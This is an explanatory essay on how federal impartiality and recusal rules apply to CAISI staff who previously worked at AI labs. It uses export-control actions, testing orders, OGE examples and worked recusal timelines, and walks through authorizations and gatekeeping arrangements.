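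Work on legislation is similar. A Department of the Interior guide for departing officials, which uses the same term, excludes legislation, general rulemaking and general "policies, standards or objectives" from party matters. A CAISI employee could therefore advise Congress on a bill that would make all frontier developers report serious accidents. The same reasoning would not cover a bill to compensate one named lab for its losses.

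A national strategy is usually broader still. Under OGE's regulation on the financial-conflict statute, for example, the US response to an invasion of an ally is not a particular matter because it involves the interests of every part of society, but a discussion of whether to seize a particular oil tanker is one. Likewise, an adviser to the Super Intelligence Force could help assess what AI will do to the economy without raising an impartiality question. But if the group discussed whether the government should take a stake in the adviser's former lab, the lab would be a party to that discussion.

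### The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic

The Commerce Department took a clear party-specific action on June 12, 2026, when Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that foreign nationals could not use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without an export license. The restriction applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not easily separate US users from foreign ones, so it disabled both models for everyone (S&P Global, 2026). *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) quotes a June 30 letter in which Lutnick told the company that it no longer needed a license.

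The first letter was probably an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has often sent such letters about semiconductor exports to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter went to one company and restricted what that company could do, which is enough for the impartiality rules to cover it.

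The party matter included more than the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision was based on an evaluation of the models' risks. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI as the part of the department responsible for that work, S&P Global reports. Testers at CAISI could therefore take part in an export-control case without seeing the letter.

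Anthropic was a party to any assessment of its models for this purpose, to the decision to restrict them and to the talks about lifting the restriction. An engineer who left Anthropic on March 1, 2026, and joined CAISI a month later would therefore have had to consider recusal from all of this work. According to Axios' *They screwed us*, three senior Anthropic technical employees were due to meet Commerce officials the Monday after the letter. The engineer might well have known them.

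The need to consider recusal would have arisen before June 12. OGE's regulation on former officials, which uses the same definition of a party matter, covers internal discussion of whether to take enforcement action against a company, even if the agency has not yet filed charges. The discussions about Anthropic's models also focused on an identified company before anyone signed a letter.

It is harder to say whether Amazon was a party. Axios reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary the day before the letter to warn that users could bypass the models' safeguards. Kessler told the committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call". A company that only passes on a warning is probably not a party, but it would look more like one if it then supplied evidence and argued for the restriction. Either way, a CAISI tester who had left Amazon that spring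 would have had good reason to use the catch-all provision before checking whether Amazon's warning was correct.

A license requirement for all models above a certain capability level would be a general matter, even if the dispute with Anthropic had prompted it. Kessler expects the government to write more rules on the release of frontier models. The former Anthropic engineer could help write these rules, including one setting the threshold for whether Anthropic's next model needs a license.

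Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the same hearing that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters to individual companies instead of transparent rules for everyone. General rules would probably treat the companies more fairly. But the impartiality rules restrict the companies' former employees less when they write general rules than when they send such letters.

### When a matter gains or loses parties

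A project can acquire specific parties after it begins. Under OGE's regulation on former officials, a contract ordinarily does so when the government receives a proposal or an earlier expression of interest. This can happen sooner if the agency has already identified a company, for example because it plans to buy from that company without a competition.

Suppose CAISI wants to buy computing power. An engineer who recently left a cloud-computing company could help decide how much the office needs before any supplier has been identified. When the company writes to say it is interested, it becomes a party, and the engineer must consider recusal. If CAISI had planned all along to buy only from that company, the engineer should have considered recusal from the start.

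The executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), creates a process that involves both kinds of work. It directs several agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities and a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order does not authorize the government to require a license to release a model.

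A former Lab A employee who helps develop a test under this order would move in and out of party matters:

1. The team designs hacking tasks for use on any frontier model. This is a general matter.
2. The team chooses Lab A's unreleased model for the first trial. Lab A becomes a party when the team starts arranging the trial, before anyone runs a test.
3. Lab A disputes its score, and the team considers whether to change it. Lab A is still a party.
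4. The team uses what it has learned to improve the tasks for all future models. This is a general matter again.
5. The government decides whether Lab A's finished model meets the threshold. This is a party matter.

The former employee may do the first and fourth steps, and should consider recusal from the others. The third and fourth steps are the hardest to tell apart. If the team is rewriting a task because Lab A says that task treated its model unfairly, and Lab A's score depends on the outcome, the work still concerns Lab A and is not a general matter, even if the agenda omits the lab's name. Setting the threshold also concerns a specific lab if officials are really choosing the number to include or exclude that lab's next model.

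While officials were still considering the order, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that AI models should be proved safe before release "just like an FDA drug" (Goldman 2026, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). In drug regulation, deciding what evidence all drugmakers must provide is a general matter, while reviewing one company's drug is a party matter. The final order has no mandatory approval step, but a decision about one lab's model is also a party matter because it concerns a specific company.

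The order also involves companies that do not build models. The government and the developer may choose trusted partners, such as a cybersecurity firm, to receive a model early. An official who recently left such a firm would have to consider recusal from that choice, even if they had no tie to the developer.

A company can also stop being a party to a matter. If Lab A withdraws from a contract competition, it is no longer a party to the choice among the remaining bidders. Its former employee could then in principle join the evaluation, but should first tell an ethics official why they had stayed out. If Lab A is likely to return as a subcontractor to one of the bidders, the concern about impartiality largely remains.

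### Testing a former employer's rival

An engineer who leaves Lab A for CAISI will probably soon be asked to test a model from Lab B. Lab A is not a party to a test of Lab B's model alone, so the engineer's covered relationship with Lab A does not require them to consider recusal. The covered-payment rule does not apply either, however much Lab A paid the engineer for leaving. Only the catch-all provision for other circumstances could still apply.

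OGE's example of a General Services Administration employee buying a restaurant from a property developer keeps the employee away from both the developer's bid and a competitor's. Because the two were bidding against each other, a low mark for the competitor would directly help the developer. The example therefore may not require recusal from work on a competitor when the former employer is not also competing.

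The example therefore supports recusal if Lab A and Lab B are bidding for the same contract, or if a report will rank their models. It gives much weaker support for recusal from a separate test of Lab B's model, because nobody is choosing between the two labs, although a bad result might help Lab A indirectly.

Rivalry alone should not be enough to require recusal under the catch-all. If it were, an engineer from any leading lab would have to stay out of tests of all the others, because they all compete with one another. OGE could have written a rule against working on a former employer's competitors but did not.

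The doubt can be more serious if the engineer led the Lab A product that Lab B's model is meant to replace, or if a bad result might delay Lab B's release in the same month that Lab A plans its own. In either case the engineer should ask an ethics official before starting. The doubt is less serious if the engineer runs a fixed set of questions that a computer scores, because that leaves little room to favor anyone.

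Lab B may worry more about its secrets than about a biased score. The engineer would see an unreleased model, perhaps without its full safeguards, and might return to Lab A in two years. The impartiality rules do not address the risk that the engineer would take Lab B's secrets along, although other rules restrict the use of confidential information.

The executive order makes early access subject to confidentiality and "insider-risk" requirements, which could include limits on who may see a model, but outsiders cannot easily check whether they do. The government finalized its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. Khanna's letter to Lutnick also cites reports that CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements.

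### Standards that decide a former employer's fortunes

The largest gap in the two rules concerns standards and policy. Suppose a security engineer spent three years building Lab A's system to protect its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The engineer leaves with no stock and joins CAISI a month later. CAISI is helping draft a voluntary standard on protecting weights, and federal agencies plan to buy only from labs that meet it.

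The engineer recommends the design they know best. Lab A already complies, while its three main rivals would each need a year to rebuild their systems. During that year, Lab A has almost no competition in the federal market.

Neither rule requires the engineer to stay out of this work. The standard is a general matter, even though it affects Lab A's revenue far more than most model tests would. If Lab A had also paid the engineer $200,000 to join the government, the two-year recusal would still not cover the standard. But the engineer would have to consider whether to recuse from a routine test of Lab A's least important product.

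The catch-all provision only partly closes the gap. It applies to any particular matter, so the engineer could use it to raise the question. But the regulation's binding recusal requirement, 5 CFR 2635.502(e), refers only to party matters, and only to doubts that arise from a covered relationship or a household member's finances. Even if the engineer and the agency designee agreed that a reasonable person would doubt the engineer's impartiality, paragraph (e) would not expressly require the engineer to stop working on the standard.

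An example about the Labor Department shows why the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) limits the impartiality rule to matters with specific parties. An employee there helps draft safety legislation for all employers with five or more workers, and the employee's spouse is an administrative assistant at a large corporation that will face higher costs. OGE concludes that the employee may continue and need not worry about appearances, because the legislation has no specific parties. The corporation is one of a vast number of employers, so it would be odd to suspect that the employee was writing a national law to suit it.

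There are also practical arguments for the line. A government that wants workable AI standards needs people who have built AI systems, and a rule barring them from general matters would keep many of them away from the work they know best. More people also review a standard than a test report, and rivals can often comment on a draft and point out if it favors one company's design.

These arguments are less convincing for frontier AI. A standard for five developers is much closer to a contract with one of them than to a law for every employer with five workers. The benchmarks under the June order are classified, so public comment cannot correct a biased draft. A standard may also apply to every model for years, while a test usually covers only one.

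The line is still useful as a rule for the whole executive branch, because it is fairly easy to apply and most general matters affect far more than five companies. But it is poorly suited to an office whose standards affect only a few labs and whose staff used to work for them. Some reformers would extend the bar to general matters. In its rulemaking, the Office of Government Ethics (2024) declined to add duties from recent presidential ethics pledges to the Standards, leaving each administration to decide whether its appointees needed stricter rules.

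CAISI supervisors can reassign work without a new rule, even when the work raises no concern under the impartiality rules. For example, a manager could assign the security engineer to biological-weapons tests of other labs' models and give the weights standard to a colleague.

The manager could also let the engineer explain how such systems work and have someone else choose among the designs. But this protection depends on the manager knowing what the engineer built at Lab A and thinking it matters. Another manager might assign the engineer to lead the drafting because of that experience, and neither rule would prevent it.

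## Deciding between recusal and authorization

When an official has a covered relationship with a party to a matter, the covered-relationship rule calls for up to three decisions:

1. The official judges whether a reasonable person who knew the relevant facts would question their impartiality. If so, they stay out unless the agency designee clears or authorizes them.
2. The designee may make the same judgment independently. If the designee finds that doubts are unlikely, the official may take part without an authorization.
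3. If the designee finds that doubts are likely, they weigh the government's interest in the official's participation against the damage to confidence in the agency's work. They then authorize the official or require recusal.

### What a reasonable person would question

The reasonable person in the rule is well informed, so an engineer can't join an evaluation on the grounds that nobody outside the office knows where they used to work. They also don't have to stay out because a commentator distrusts everyone from Silicon Valley. FDA's *Procedures for Evaluating Appearance Issues and Granting Authorizations for Participation* (2016), draft guidance for the agency's advisory committees of scientific experts, makes both points. It quotes OGE's 1992 explanation that the reasonable-person standard disregards the views of "the unreasonable, uninformed, or overly zealous."

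Some ties to a former employer are too slight to raise doubts about an official's impartiality. Suppose an engineer spent two weeks as a contractor on Google's maps app, and eight months later CAISI asks them to renew a small order for Google's office software. Google is a party to the order, but the engineer could reasonably conclude that nobody who knew the facts would object. The decision would be harder if CAISI asked them to test Google's newest AI model.

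An official who is unsure whether to recuse can ask a supervisor, an ethics official or the designee. The designee usually acts on what the official reports, but can also review the matter independently or at a manager's request, even after the official has recused. The designee can therefore put an overcautious engineer back on a test, or remove one who saw no problem with taking part.

The FDA draft also treats some older ties as grounds for doubt, such as a long and valuable company relationship that ended more than a year earlier. Under the draft, the agency may require committee members to recuse themselves from general matters if people could reasonably question their impartiality. This goes further than the regulation's binding recusal requirement, which covers only party matters.

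### Ordinary hires and Senate-confirmed nominees

Most new arrivals judge case by case whether a matter raises a question about their impartiality. For Senate-confirmed nominees, the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) has decided in advance that a party matter involving a recent employer does. For example, Ethan Klein, a nominee for US Chief Technology Officer, had worked for Scale AI, the investment bank Lazard and Stanford University. In an ethics agreement (OGE, 2025), Klein promises to stay out of party matters involving each of them for a year after resigning from it, unless authorized to take part.

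The promise applies regardless of what a reasonable person would think, even when the designee finds doubts unlikely. The engineer who once worked on Google's maps could renew the software order without asking anyone, but a nominee with the same two weeks of work and the same agreement would need an authorization. Klein's agreement makes the same promise about the satellite company Maxar for as long as Klein's spouse works there.

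CAISI's technical staff and any director appointed by the Commerce Department are ordinary hires, so neither Collin Burns nor Chris Fall needed a Senate vote. The acting director, Arvind Raman, is an exception because he also runs NIST, a post that requires Senate confirmation. A standard nominee's recusal would keep him out of matters in which Purdue University is a party, but not those in which an AI lab is a party. Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross also hold Senate-confirmed posts at the White House, but most of their staff do not.

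The White House removed Burns when it learned that he had worked for Anthropic. He had also been a researcher at OpenAI, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). The impartiality rule required only that he consider recusing himself from matters in which a recent employer was a party. It did not require his removal. Recusal would still have been awkward, because the head of a testing office would normally oversee every test.

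### The six factors, applied to an office's only specialist

The regulation lists six factors that a designee may consider when deciding whether to grant an authorization. The list is not exhaustive, and OGE has described the decision as a matter of judgment with no single correct answer.

A hypothetical researcher leaves Lab A on March 1, 2027, and joins CAISI a month later. They have no stock in the lab, which owes them nothing and made no covered payment. At Lab A they spent three years designing tests of whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. In July the lab gives CAISI a new model, which the lab plans to release in three weeks. The researcher did not work on this model but is the only person in the office who can test it for the same danger.

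| Factor | In favor of authorizing the researcher | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the relationship | It is over, and no money is outstanding | It ended four months ago and involved closely related work |
| Effect on the lab's finances | The lab may release the model whatever the result | The lab earns most of its revenue from its models, and a bad result could delay this one |
| The official's role and discretion | Other officials decide what to do about the findings | The researcher chooses the questions and judges how dangerous the answers are |
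| Sensitivity of the matter | CAISI tests models regularly | The result concerns a weapon that could kill many people |
| Difficulty of reassigning the work | Nobody else in the office can do it | Another agency may have a specialist |
| Possible adjustments to duties | Colleagues can approve the questions and keep every answer | Nobody in the office can fully check the researcher's scientific judgments |

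FDA's draft applies these factors at an agency that often needs scarce experts. In one example, a committee member's consulting contract with a drug's maker ended four months before the meeting. FDA would be more willing to authorize the member if the contract had nothing to do with the drug, the fee was small, and the company had many other products. By that last factor, an official from an AI lab with one main family of models would be harder to authorize than one from Microsoft, which could absorb a delay to one model.

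To illustrate sensitivity, the Office of Government Ethics gives the example of a new Securities and Exchange Commission employee who recently worked for a brokerage house and has cut all financial ties with it. The commission is investigating the firm for insider trading. The designee may be unable to justify letting the employee join the investigation, but might authorize them to review one of the firm's routine filings. The employee's tie to the firm is the same in both cases, but their involvement is more likely to make people distrust the result of the investigation than that of the filing review.

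At CAISI, rerunning a standard set of questions after Lab A makes a minor update to a released model would be close to a routine filing. Finding out whether Lab A hid a dangerous result from the government would resemble the insider-trading investigation. The biological-weapons test falls between the two because its result could affect national security and the lab's launch date, but CAISI isn't accusing the lab of anything. FDA also considers whether a matter is likely to attract significant public interest or a lawsuit, and a finding that a major lab's new model could help build a weapon might attract both.

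The researcher's strongest argument for authorization is that the work is hard to reassign. FDA is more likely to authorize an expert when the alternatives have more serious conflicts, and this is a realistic problem in AI because many outside specialists work for Lab A or its rivals. The researcher is the only specialist at CAISI, but other agencies may have someone who can run the test. The designee should ask the Energy Department and the other agencies that already work with CAISI before accepting that nobody else can.

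The designee should also distinguish the benefits of hiring someone from the benefits of assigning them to a particular matter. Scott Kupor, the OPM director, argues that the government should accept "some modicum of risk" to gain people with private-sector experience (Rogelberg 2026, *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce*). That may be a good reason to recruit the researcher, but it does little to justify putting them on Lab A's test, because CAISI can use their skills on every other lab's models in the meantime.

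### Whether to authorize the researcher

A designee could reasonably refuse to authorize the researcher, who was on Lab A's payroll in February and whose test consists largely of judgments that no colleague can check. Rivals may wonder whether a tougher tester would have found more if the researcher finds the model safe, and Lab A may blame a grudge if the researcher finds it dangerous. Other agencies use CAISI's findings, and a disputed result may be of little use to them. Refusing also gives CAISI a reason to find a second specialist, which it could put off if the designee kept authorizing this one.

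The argument for authorizing the researcher is that the test might not happen before the model's release without them. Lab A doesn't need the government's permission to release the model, so if nobody else is available within three weeks, the public will get the model without this test. Even a result that some people doubt would be more useful to the government than no result.

Another of OGE's examples gives this argument some support. An Internal Revenue Service employee is near the end of a long audit of a company when their child takes an entry-level management job there. The employee is the only person who knows the case well. OGE concludes that the designee might let the employee finish, since the audit is essentially complete and others will review it. The CAISI researcher is in a weaker position because they worked for the lab themselves and their test has not started.

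If another agency can lend a specialist before the release date, the designee should refuse the authorization. Otherwise, a limited authorization is easier to defend than full participation or no test. Full participation is hard to justify because the test can go ahead even if the researcher does not negotiate with Lab A or approve the report.

### Limited authorizations

An authorization can cover just part of a matter. FDA's draft suggests letting a committee member join the discussion without voting, or limiting the member to giving a presentation and answering questions about it. A CAISI test may not end in a formal vote, but someone has to approve the findings, and that person doesn't have to be the researcher who ran the test.

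Taking away the vote is not enough by itself. A model's answers depend heavily on how the tester asks, so a tester who tries only a few weak questions can make a dangerous model look harmless before anyone votes. The authorization should therefore limit the researcher's discretion during the test as well. It could:

- cover the biological-weapons test of this one model and no other work involving Lab A;
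- require colleagues to approve the questions and the number of attempts before the test starts;
- require the researcher to save every answer, so that a specialist from another agency can check a sample later;
- leave the conclusions, the decision to publish and all negotiations with Lab A to other officials; and
- end when CAISI completes its findings.

If Lab A also sends the results of its in-house biology tests, someone else should assess them. The researcher designed those tests, and FDA's general principle is that people should not review their own work.

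A more cautious designee could let the researcher advise a colleague who runs the test. The researcher needs no authorization to teach a method that CAISI uses on every lab's models, because that is a general matter. But explaining what a particular answer from Lab A's model means is taking part in the test of that model, so the researcher needs authorization to do it.

### Three limits on the process

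Under 5 CFR 2635.502(f), an official's reputation for honesty is irrelevant to every decision described here, so a designee may not treat colleagues' assurances about the researcher's integrity as a reason to authorize them. The researcher's skill can count, since it affects how hard it would be to reassign the work. The restriction makes sense because a designee has no reliable way to measure honesty, and an exception for people of good reputation would tend to favor senior, well-connected officials.

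An official who has received an authorization may not later recuse from the same matter because of an appearance problem that the designee has already considered. If newspapers criticize the researcher's role halfway through the test, the researcher can't then recuse because of their old job at Lab A. They should raise any unease before the designee decides. The researcher could still raise new facts that the designee had not considered, such as a sister joining Lab A's legal team during the test. A manager can still move the researcher to other work.

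The designee doesn't have to put an authorization in writing unless the official asks. The researcher should always ask, because a written authorization shows which facts the designee knew and which tasks it covers. Without one, the researcher may struggle to show that they had permission, and there may be no document for outsiders to request.

### The authorizations for Nancy Beck

Two authorizations that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave Nancy Beck show how an agency has applied the rule to someone from the industry it regulates. Beck left the American Chemistry Council, a trade association of chemical manufacturers, in April 2017 to become a deputy head of EPA's chemical safety office. Although the post did not require Senate confirmation, EPA's ethics office treated her much like a nominee, telling her that until April 21, 2018, she needed approval to take part in any party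 matter involving the council.

The first authorization, in June 2017, allowed Beck to attend meetings with the council only if they concerned a general matter and both other interested outside parties and other EPA staff attended. In *Recusal Statement*, Beck (2017) repeated these conditions the next day and asked staff to send the council's party matters to her superior. According to the statement, she could also consider the council's comments on proposed rules, since rulemaking is a general matter. CAISI could use similar conditions to let a former Lab A employee attend a meeting on a common format for reporting accidents, as long as other labs and CAISI colleagues were there.

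The second authorization went much further. Beck had helped EPA issue three rules under the main US law on toxic chemicals, and several groups challenged them in court. She was helping to defend the rules when the council moved to join the lawsuits, which made it a party. Beck stopped and asked for a decision. In January 2018, EPA's chief ethics official authorized her to "participate fully" for the rest of the one-year period, which had 100 days left. Minoli (2018), in *Impartiality Determination to Participate in Litigation*, gave these reasons:

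- Beck had no financial conflict. She still had a retirement account from the council, but neither side was paying into it.
- He did not expect the lawsuits to affect the council's finances.
- Beck held the only non-career post in the office and had to be able to advise EPA's leaders.
- EPA needed her expertise, including her knowledge of the rules from working on them there.
- The lawsuits all began after she left the council.

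Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Beck's work on the rules at EPA was a good reason to want her help in defending them. But the memorandum doesn't explain why lawsuits that the council chose to join would not affect its finances. The lawsuits might not have changed the council's own income, but its member companies were subject to the rules. The memorandum lists all six factors, but its reasons don't address how sensitive the lawsuits were or whether a narrower role would have been enough.

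It also matters less that the lawsuits were new, because Beck had already argued the council's case on the underlying subject. In a 2017 complaint to EPA's inspector general, the watchdog group CREW pointed out that Beck had filed comments for the council on the proposed risk evaluation and prioritization rules, two of the three rules at issue in court. Similarly, a CAISI test of a new model could raise questions that a researcher had argued about on the lab's behalf.

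Both authorizations became public through records requests. EPA told CREW in March 2018 that it had not given Beck any waivers under the financial-conflict statute.

Beck returned to EPA in 2025 from a law firm where her clients had included the same council. *Trump EPA appointees leapfrog ethics hurdles* (Borst and Bogardus, 2025) reports that she and at least four other appointees received limited authorizations that March. The conclusion it quotes is worded almost exactly like the one in Beck's 2018 memorandum, that the government's interest in the appointee's participation outweighed any concerns about impartiality. Because that sentence restates the legal test, a reader can judge an authorization only by the facts and reasons that precede the conclusion.

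A search of public sources found no authorization for an official who came from an AI company in 2025 or 2026. Some may exist, since agencies don't have to publish them or even write them down. Klein's ethics agreement shows that he would need one to work on Scale AI's party matters within a year of resigning from the company, but it doesn't show whether he requested one.

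## Carrying out a recusal in a small AI office

An official who has no authorization or waiver must stay out of the matter, which takes some planning in an office as small as CAISI. In *Recusal Obligation and Screening Arrangements* (1999), Stephen Potts, then the director of OGE, summed up the duty as "just don't do it" and gave agency ethics officials practical advice on carrying it out. OGE updated the memorandum in 2014.

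A recused official keeps the legal power to act but chooses not to use it. A director who left Lab A last month could still sign an agreement with the lab. Unless the office changes how it routes its work, the agreement will reach the director as usual.

Taking part also covers more than the final decision. According to Potts, it can include preliminary discussions, interim evaluations, review at intermediate levels and supervision of the people doing the work. A tester recused from Lab A matters should therefore not comment on the draft questions for its model, attend the planning meeting or help a colleague interpret an odd answer.

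An official who merely knows that the test is under way is not participating in it. The financial-conflict statute covers only "personal and substantial" participation, which excludes perfunctory involvement and work on peripheral issues. The recusal requirements in the two impartiality regulations are not limited to substantial participation, so an official should not use the statute's limit to justify doing small tasks on a former employer's test.

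### Notice and a replacement

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Executive Branch* requires officials who learn that they must recuse from assigned work to take whatever steps are necessary to stay out of it. They may give notice orally or in writing to an ethics official, coworkers or a supervisor. The most useful person to tell is whoever assigns the work. The covered-payment rule has no notice provision, but the same steps make sense there too.

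New arrivals should tell their supervisors about likely conflicts in their first week, before anyone assigns them a test. The Standards advise officials to warn their supervisors if their duties are likely to lead to a financial conflict, so that the supervisors can avoid assigning them that work.

When an official is recused from a matter, someone else has to handle it. If a recused manager passes the matter to a subordinate, Potts advises naming a substitute supervisor for it, because the subordinate would otherwise still report on it to the manager. The memorandum's model notice names the replacement and the substitute supervisor, describes the matters likely to come up, and includes a promise of updates when circumstances change.

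A CAISI tester's notice to colleagues could be short:

> Until February 20, 2028, I will not take part in any test, agreement or other matter in which Lab A is a party. Please send that work to the deputy for testing and leave me off emails about it.

This notice doesn't mention any payment, because colleagues need only the lab's name, the kind of work and the end date. The ethics official should have the full details.

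An office can also appoint a gatekeeper, who screens the official's messages and redirects anything the recusal covers. The Department of the Interior's *Guidelines for Gatekeepers* tell the gatekeeper to start by learning the names of the people and organizations involved. At CAISI, the natural choice would be the person who schedules tests or receives requests from the labs. If documents reach the official through one colleague and meeting requests through another, both can screen. The official remains responsible for anything the gatekeepers miss.

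Potts also reminds officials that they have a duty to do their work unless a conflict or appearance problem prevents it. A tester who avoids every project that mentions Lab A, including general standards they are free to work on, leaves colleagues with more work than the rules require. But an official who commits to recuse under the catch-all provision because of a friendship or similar tie is bound by that commitment.

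### When a written statement is compulsory

Most officials have to put a recusal in writing only if an ethics official or the person who assigns their work tells them to, or if they need to show that they have complied with an ethics agreement.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an agency may require an ethics agreement from any official who files a financial disclosure report, not only from Senate-confirmed nominees. To document a recusal under an agreement, the official supplies a statement that lists the specific matters or subjects and explains how the agency will enforce the recusal.

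In the regulation's example, a new safety board employee owns airline stock and has agreed to stay out of accident investigations involving that airline. She emails the agency's chief ethics official to recuse herself. She then emails her supervisor and subordinates to ask them not to send her the airline's matters, and copies the ethics official.

Senior officials who file public financial disclosures must also report in writing any negotiations for a job in industry within three business days of starting them, and give notice of any resulting recusal.

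Everyone else should still write the recusal down, since a record protects both the official and the agency if they later disagree about its scope. A written record also remains available when staff change. A CAISI tester who told Chris Fall about a recusal in May 2026 would have had to repeat it to Arvind Raman after Fall resigned in July, whereas an email to the ethics official would still have been on file.

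### The wording of an ethics agreement

A former-employer clause for a researcher who resigned from Lab A on January 15, 2026, might read:

> For one year after my resignation from Lab A on January 15, 2026, I will not take part in any particular matter involving specific parties in which I know Lab A is a party or represents a party, unless the agency designee first authorizes me under 5 CFR 2635.502(d).

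The clause names the lab, gives the date the year starts and identifies who can release the researcher from the recusal. A recusal for a covered payment needs a separate clause, because it ends on a different date and only a written waiver can lift it early.

An official who has had several employers may have recusals that end on different dates. ProPublica's *Ethan A. Klein* records that Klein's summer job at Lazard ended in August 2024 and his internship at Scale AI ended in January 2025. If the one-year periods ran from those dates, the Lazard recusal ended in August 2025 and the Scale AI recusal in January 2026.

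In the agreement, which the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) publishes, Klein also promised to certify compliance within 90 days of confirmation and not to change the terms without OGE's approval. According to OGE's *Certification of Ethics Agreement Compliance*, an appointee who does not provide the required information may be reported to the Senate and the head of the agency. The appointee could also have to recuse themselves from matters because nobody can be sure that they have made the resignations and sales they promised.

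A new arrival who promises only to consider conflicts "case by case" is promising little more than to obey the law. Potts warned against relying on such general promises, because a promise that names no specific interests may not alert the official when a conflict arises. A gatekeeper would also have no names to look for, so the official would have to notice each conflict alone, perhaps a day before a test is due.

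Case-by-case decisions are still necessary for ties that nobody could list in advance, such as a close friend who joins Lab B next year. But when a researcher arrives from Lab A, the office already knows that matters involving Lab A will raise impartiality concerns.

### One researcher's calendar

Suppose a researcher resigns from Lab A on January 15, 2026. On February 20 the lab pays them $400,000 in cash for forfeited stock. It decided on the payment after learning of the federal job, and no qualifying program provided for it. The researcher joins CAISI on March 2, sells their vested private shares on October 1, and receives a bonus from Lab A on March 15, 2027. The lab fixed the amount before the researcher left and pays it under its normal plan.

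| Tie to Lab A | How to find the end date | Recusal ends | What could lift it earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vested shares | Date of sale | October 1, 2026 | An earlier sale, or a waiver under 18 U.S.C. 208(b) |
| Former job | One year from resignation | January 15, 2027 | Authorization by the agency designee |
| Unpaid bonus | Date of payment | March 15, 2027 | Earlier payment, giving up the bonus, or authorization by the agency designee |
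| $400,000 covered payment | Two years from receipt | February 20, 2028 | Written waiver under 5 CFR 2635.503(c) |

Until October 1, 2026, the shares could also keep the researcher out of general matters, such as a security standard for every frontier developer. The researcher can work on the standard after selling the shares. If the bonus depended on Lab A's profits, the researcher would usually have to wait until the lab had settled the amount.

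The researcher's recusals for the former job and the bonus end on January 15 and March 15, 2027, but their assignments stay the same because the covered payment still keeps them out of the same party matters. If their notice said only "for one year after leaving Lab A", they might start testing its models 13 months too early.

To test Lab A's model in November 2026, the researcher would need both a written waiver for the covered payment and an authorization that covers the former job and the unpaid bonus. The waiver is harder to get because it depends on the size of the payment, and $400,000 is a large sum.

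Without the $400,000, the last recusal would end on March 15, 2027, about 11 months earlier. In that case, the agency designee could authorize the researcher to test Lab A's models from October 1, 2026, after the sale of the shares. Even without an authorization, the researcher would be free to test them on January 15, 2027, if Lab A had paid the bonus by then. The $400,000 payment lengthens the recusal and prevents CAISI from shortening it through an authorization, which would otherwise be the most realistic way to do so.

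An ethics agreement would add another deadline, because it normally allows no more than three months for a promised action such as selling shares. If the researcher had signed one on March 2 promising to sell, the October sale would have been about four months late unless the agency's chief ethics official had granted more time for unusual hardship.

### Directors who set priorities or review drafts

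A recused director can still run the office. But under the financial-conflict statute, direct and active supervision of a subordinate's work on a matter counts as personal participation. A director who edits the draft findings on Lab A's model is taking part, even if a deputy signs the report.

Priorities are harder to classify. Deciding to test every lab's models for biological risks before cyber risks is a general matter. But a decision to delay Lab A's test to make time for Lab B's test directly concerns Lab A, as does a decision to move the best tester off Lab A's model. A director should also be careful when setting a general priority if Lab A is the only lab with a test due that month.

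The office should be concerned if the director's comments appear in a draft about Lab A, or if the director stays in the room when Lab A comes up at a weekly meeting. The deputy should discuss Lab A in a separate meeting with the substitute supervisor, who should approve the findings and decide how many staff the test needs. The substitute should also judge the deputy's work on that test in any performance review. Otherwise the deputy may worry about displeasing a director who controls their rating.

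The substitute would normally be someone above the director, such as the head of NIST. That isn't possible while Raman holds both posts. If Purdue University applied to CAISI for funding and Raman had to recuse himself because of his former job there, the substitute would have to come from elsewhere in NIST or the Commerce Department.

The Code of Federal Regulations gives the example of an Interior Department assistant secretary whose vacation property borders land that a national park may annex. The assistant secretary controls their own assignments, so they can recuse by not taking part. Because the post is senior, they would still be wise to give their superior a written recusal statement and tell subordinates not to raise the annexation with them.

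### Deputies from the same lab

A director who came from Lab A may hand the lab's test to a deputy they recruited from there. If the deputy is also recused from matters involving the lab, the handover does not resolve the conflict. The office can catch this by comparing the two officials' recusal notices before it names a replacement.

Recusals for two people from the same lab may end on different dates. Suppose the deputy left Lab A on June 1, 2025, with no shares, unpaid bonus or covered payment. The deputy's one-year recusal would end on June 1, 2026, and the deputy could then take over the test even though the director could not. Before doing so, the deputy should consider the catch-all provision if they are a close friend of the director or helped build the model.

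If nobody senior is free to take over the matter, CAISI can borrow a supervisor from another part of NIST or from an agency it already works with. It can also plan for recusals when hiring. For example, a director from Lab A and a deputy from Lab B can stand in for each other, except when a report compares the two labs.

An agency can order an official to sell stock when recusal becomes unworkable, either because the stock would bar them from work central to their job or because nobody else can readily do that work. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations, an Air Force employee owns $33,778 of stock in an engine maker and is up for a promotion to help develop a new fighter plane. The Air Force can make selling the stock a condition of the promotion.

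Selling stock does not end a recusal that arises from a former job or a covered payment. If recusals would keep a CAISI director out of too much of the office's work, the department has to change the director's duties, seek an authorization or waiver, or choose someone else.

### Test methods that several labs share

Small offices reuse their test methods. An engineer who is recused from testing Lab A's model can still maintain the software that scores every lab's answers, because that is a general matter. But fixing a scoring error at the request of a colleague who is testing Lab A's model could breach the recusal.

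If such a request arrives during Lab A's test, or if nobody noticed the error until Lab A's score looked odd, the repair may affect Lab A's result. Someone else should then diagnose the error and approve the repair, even if the same code will later score every other lab.

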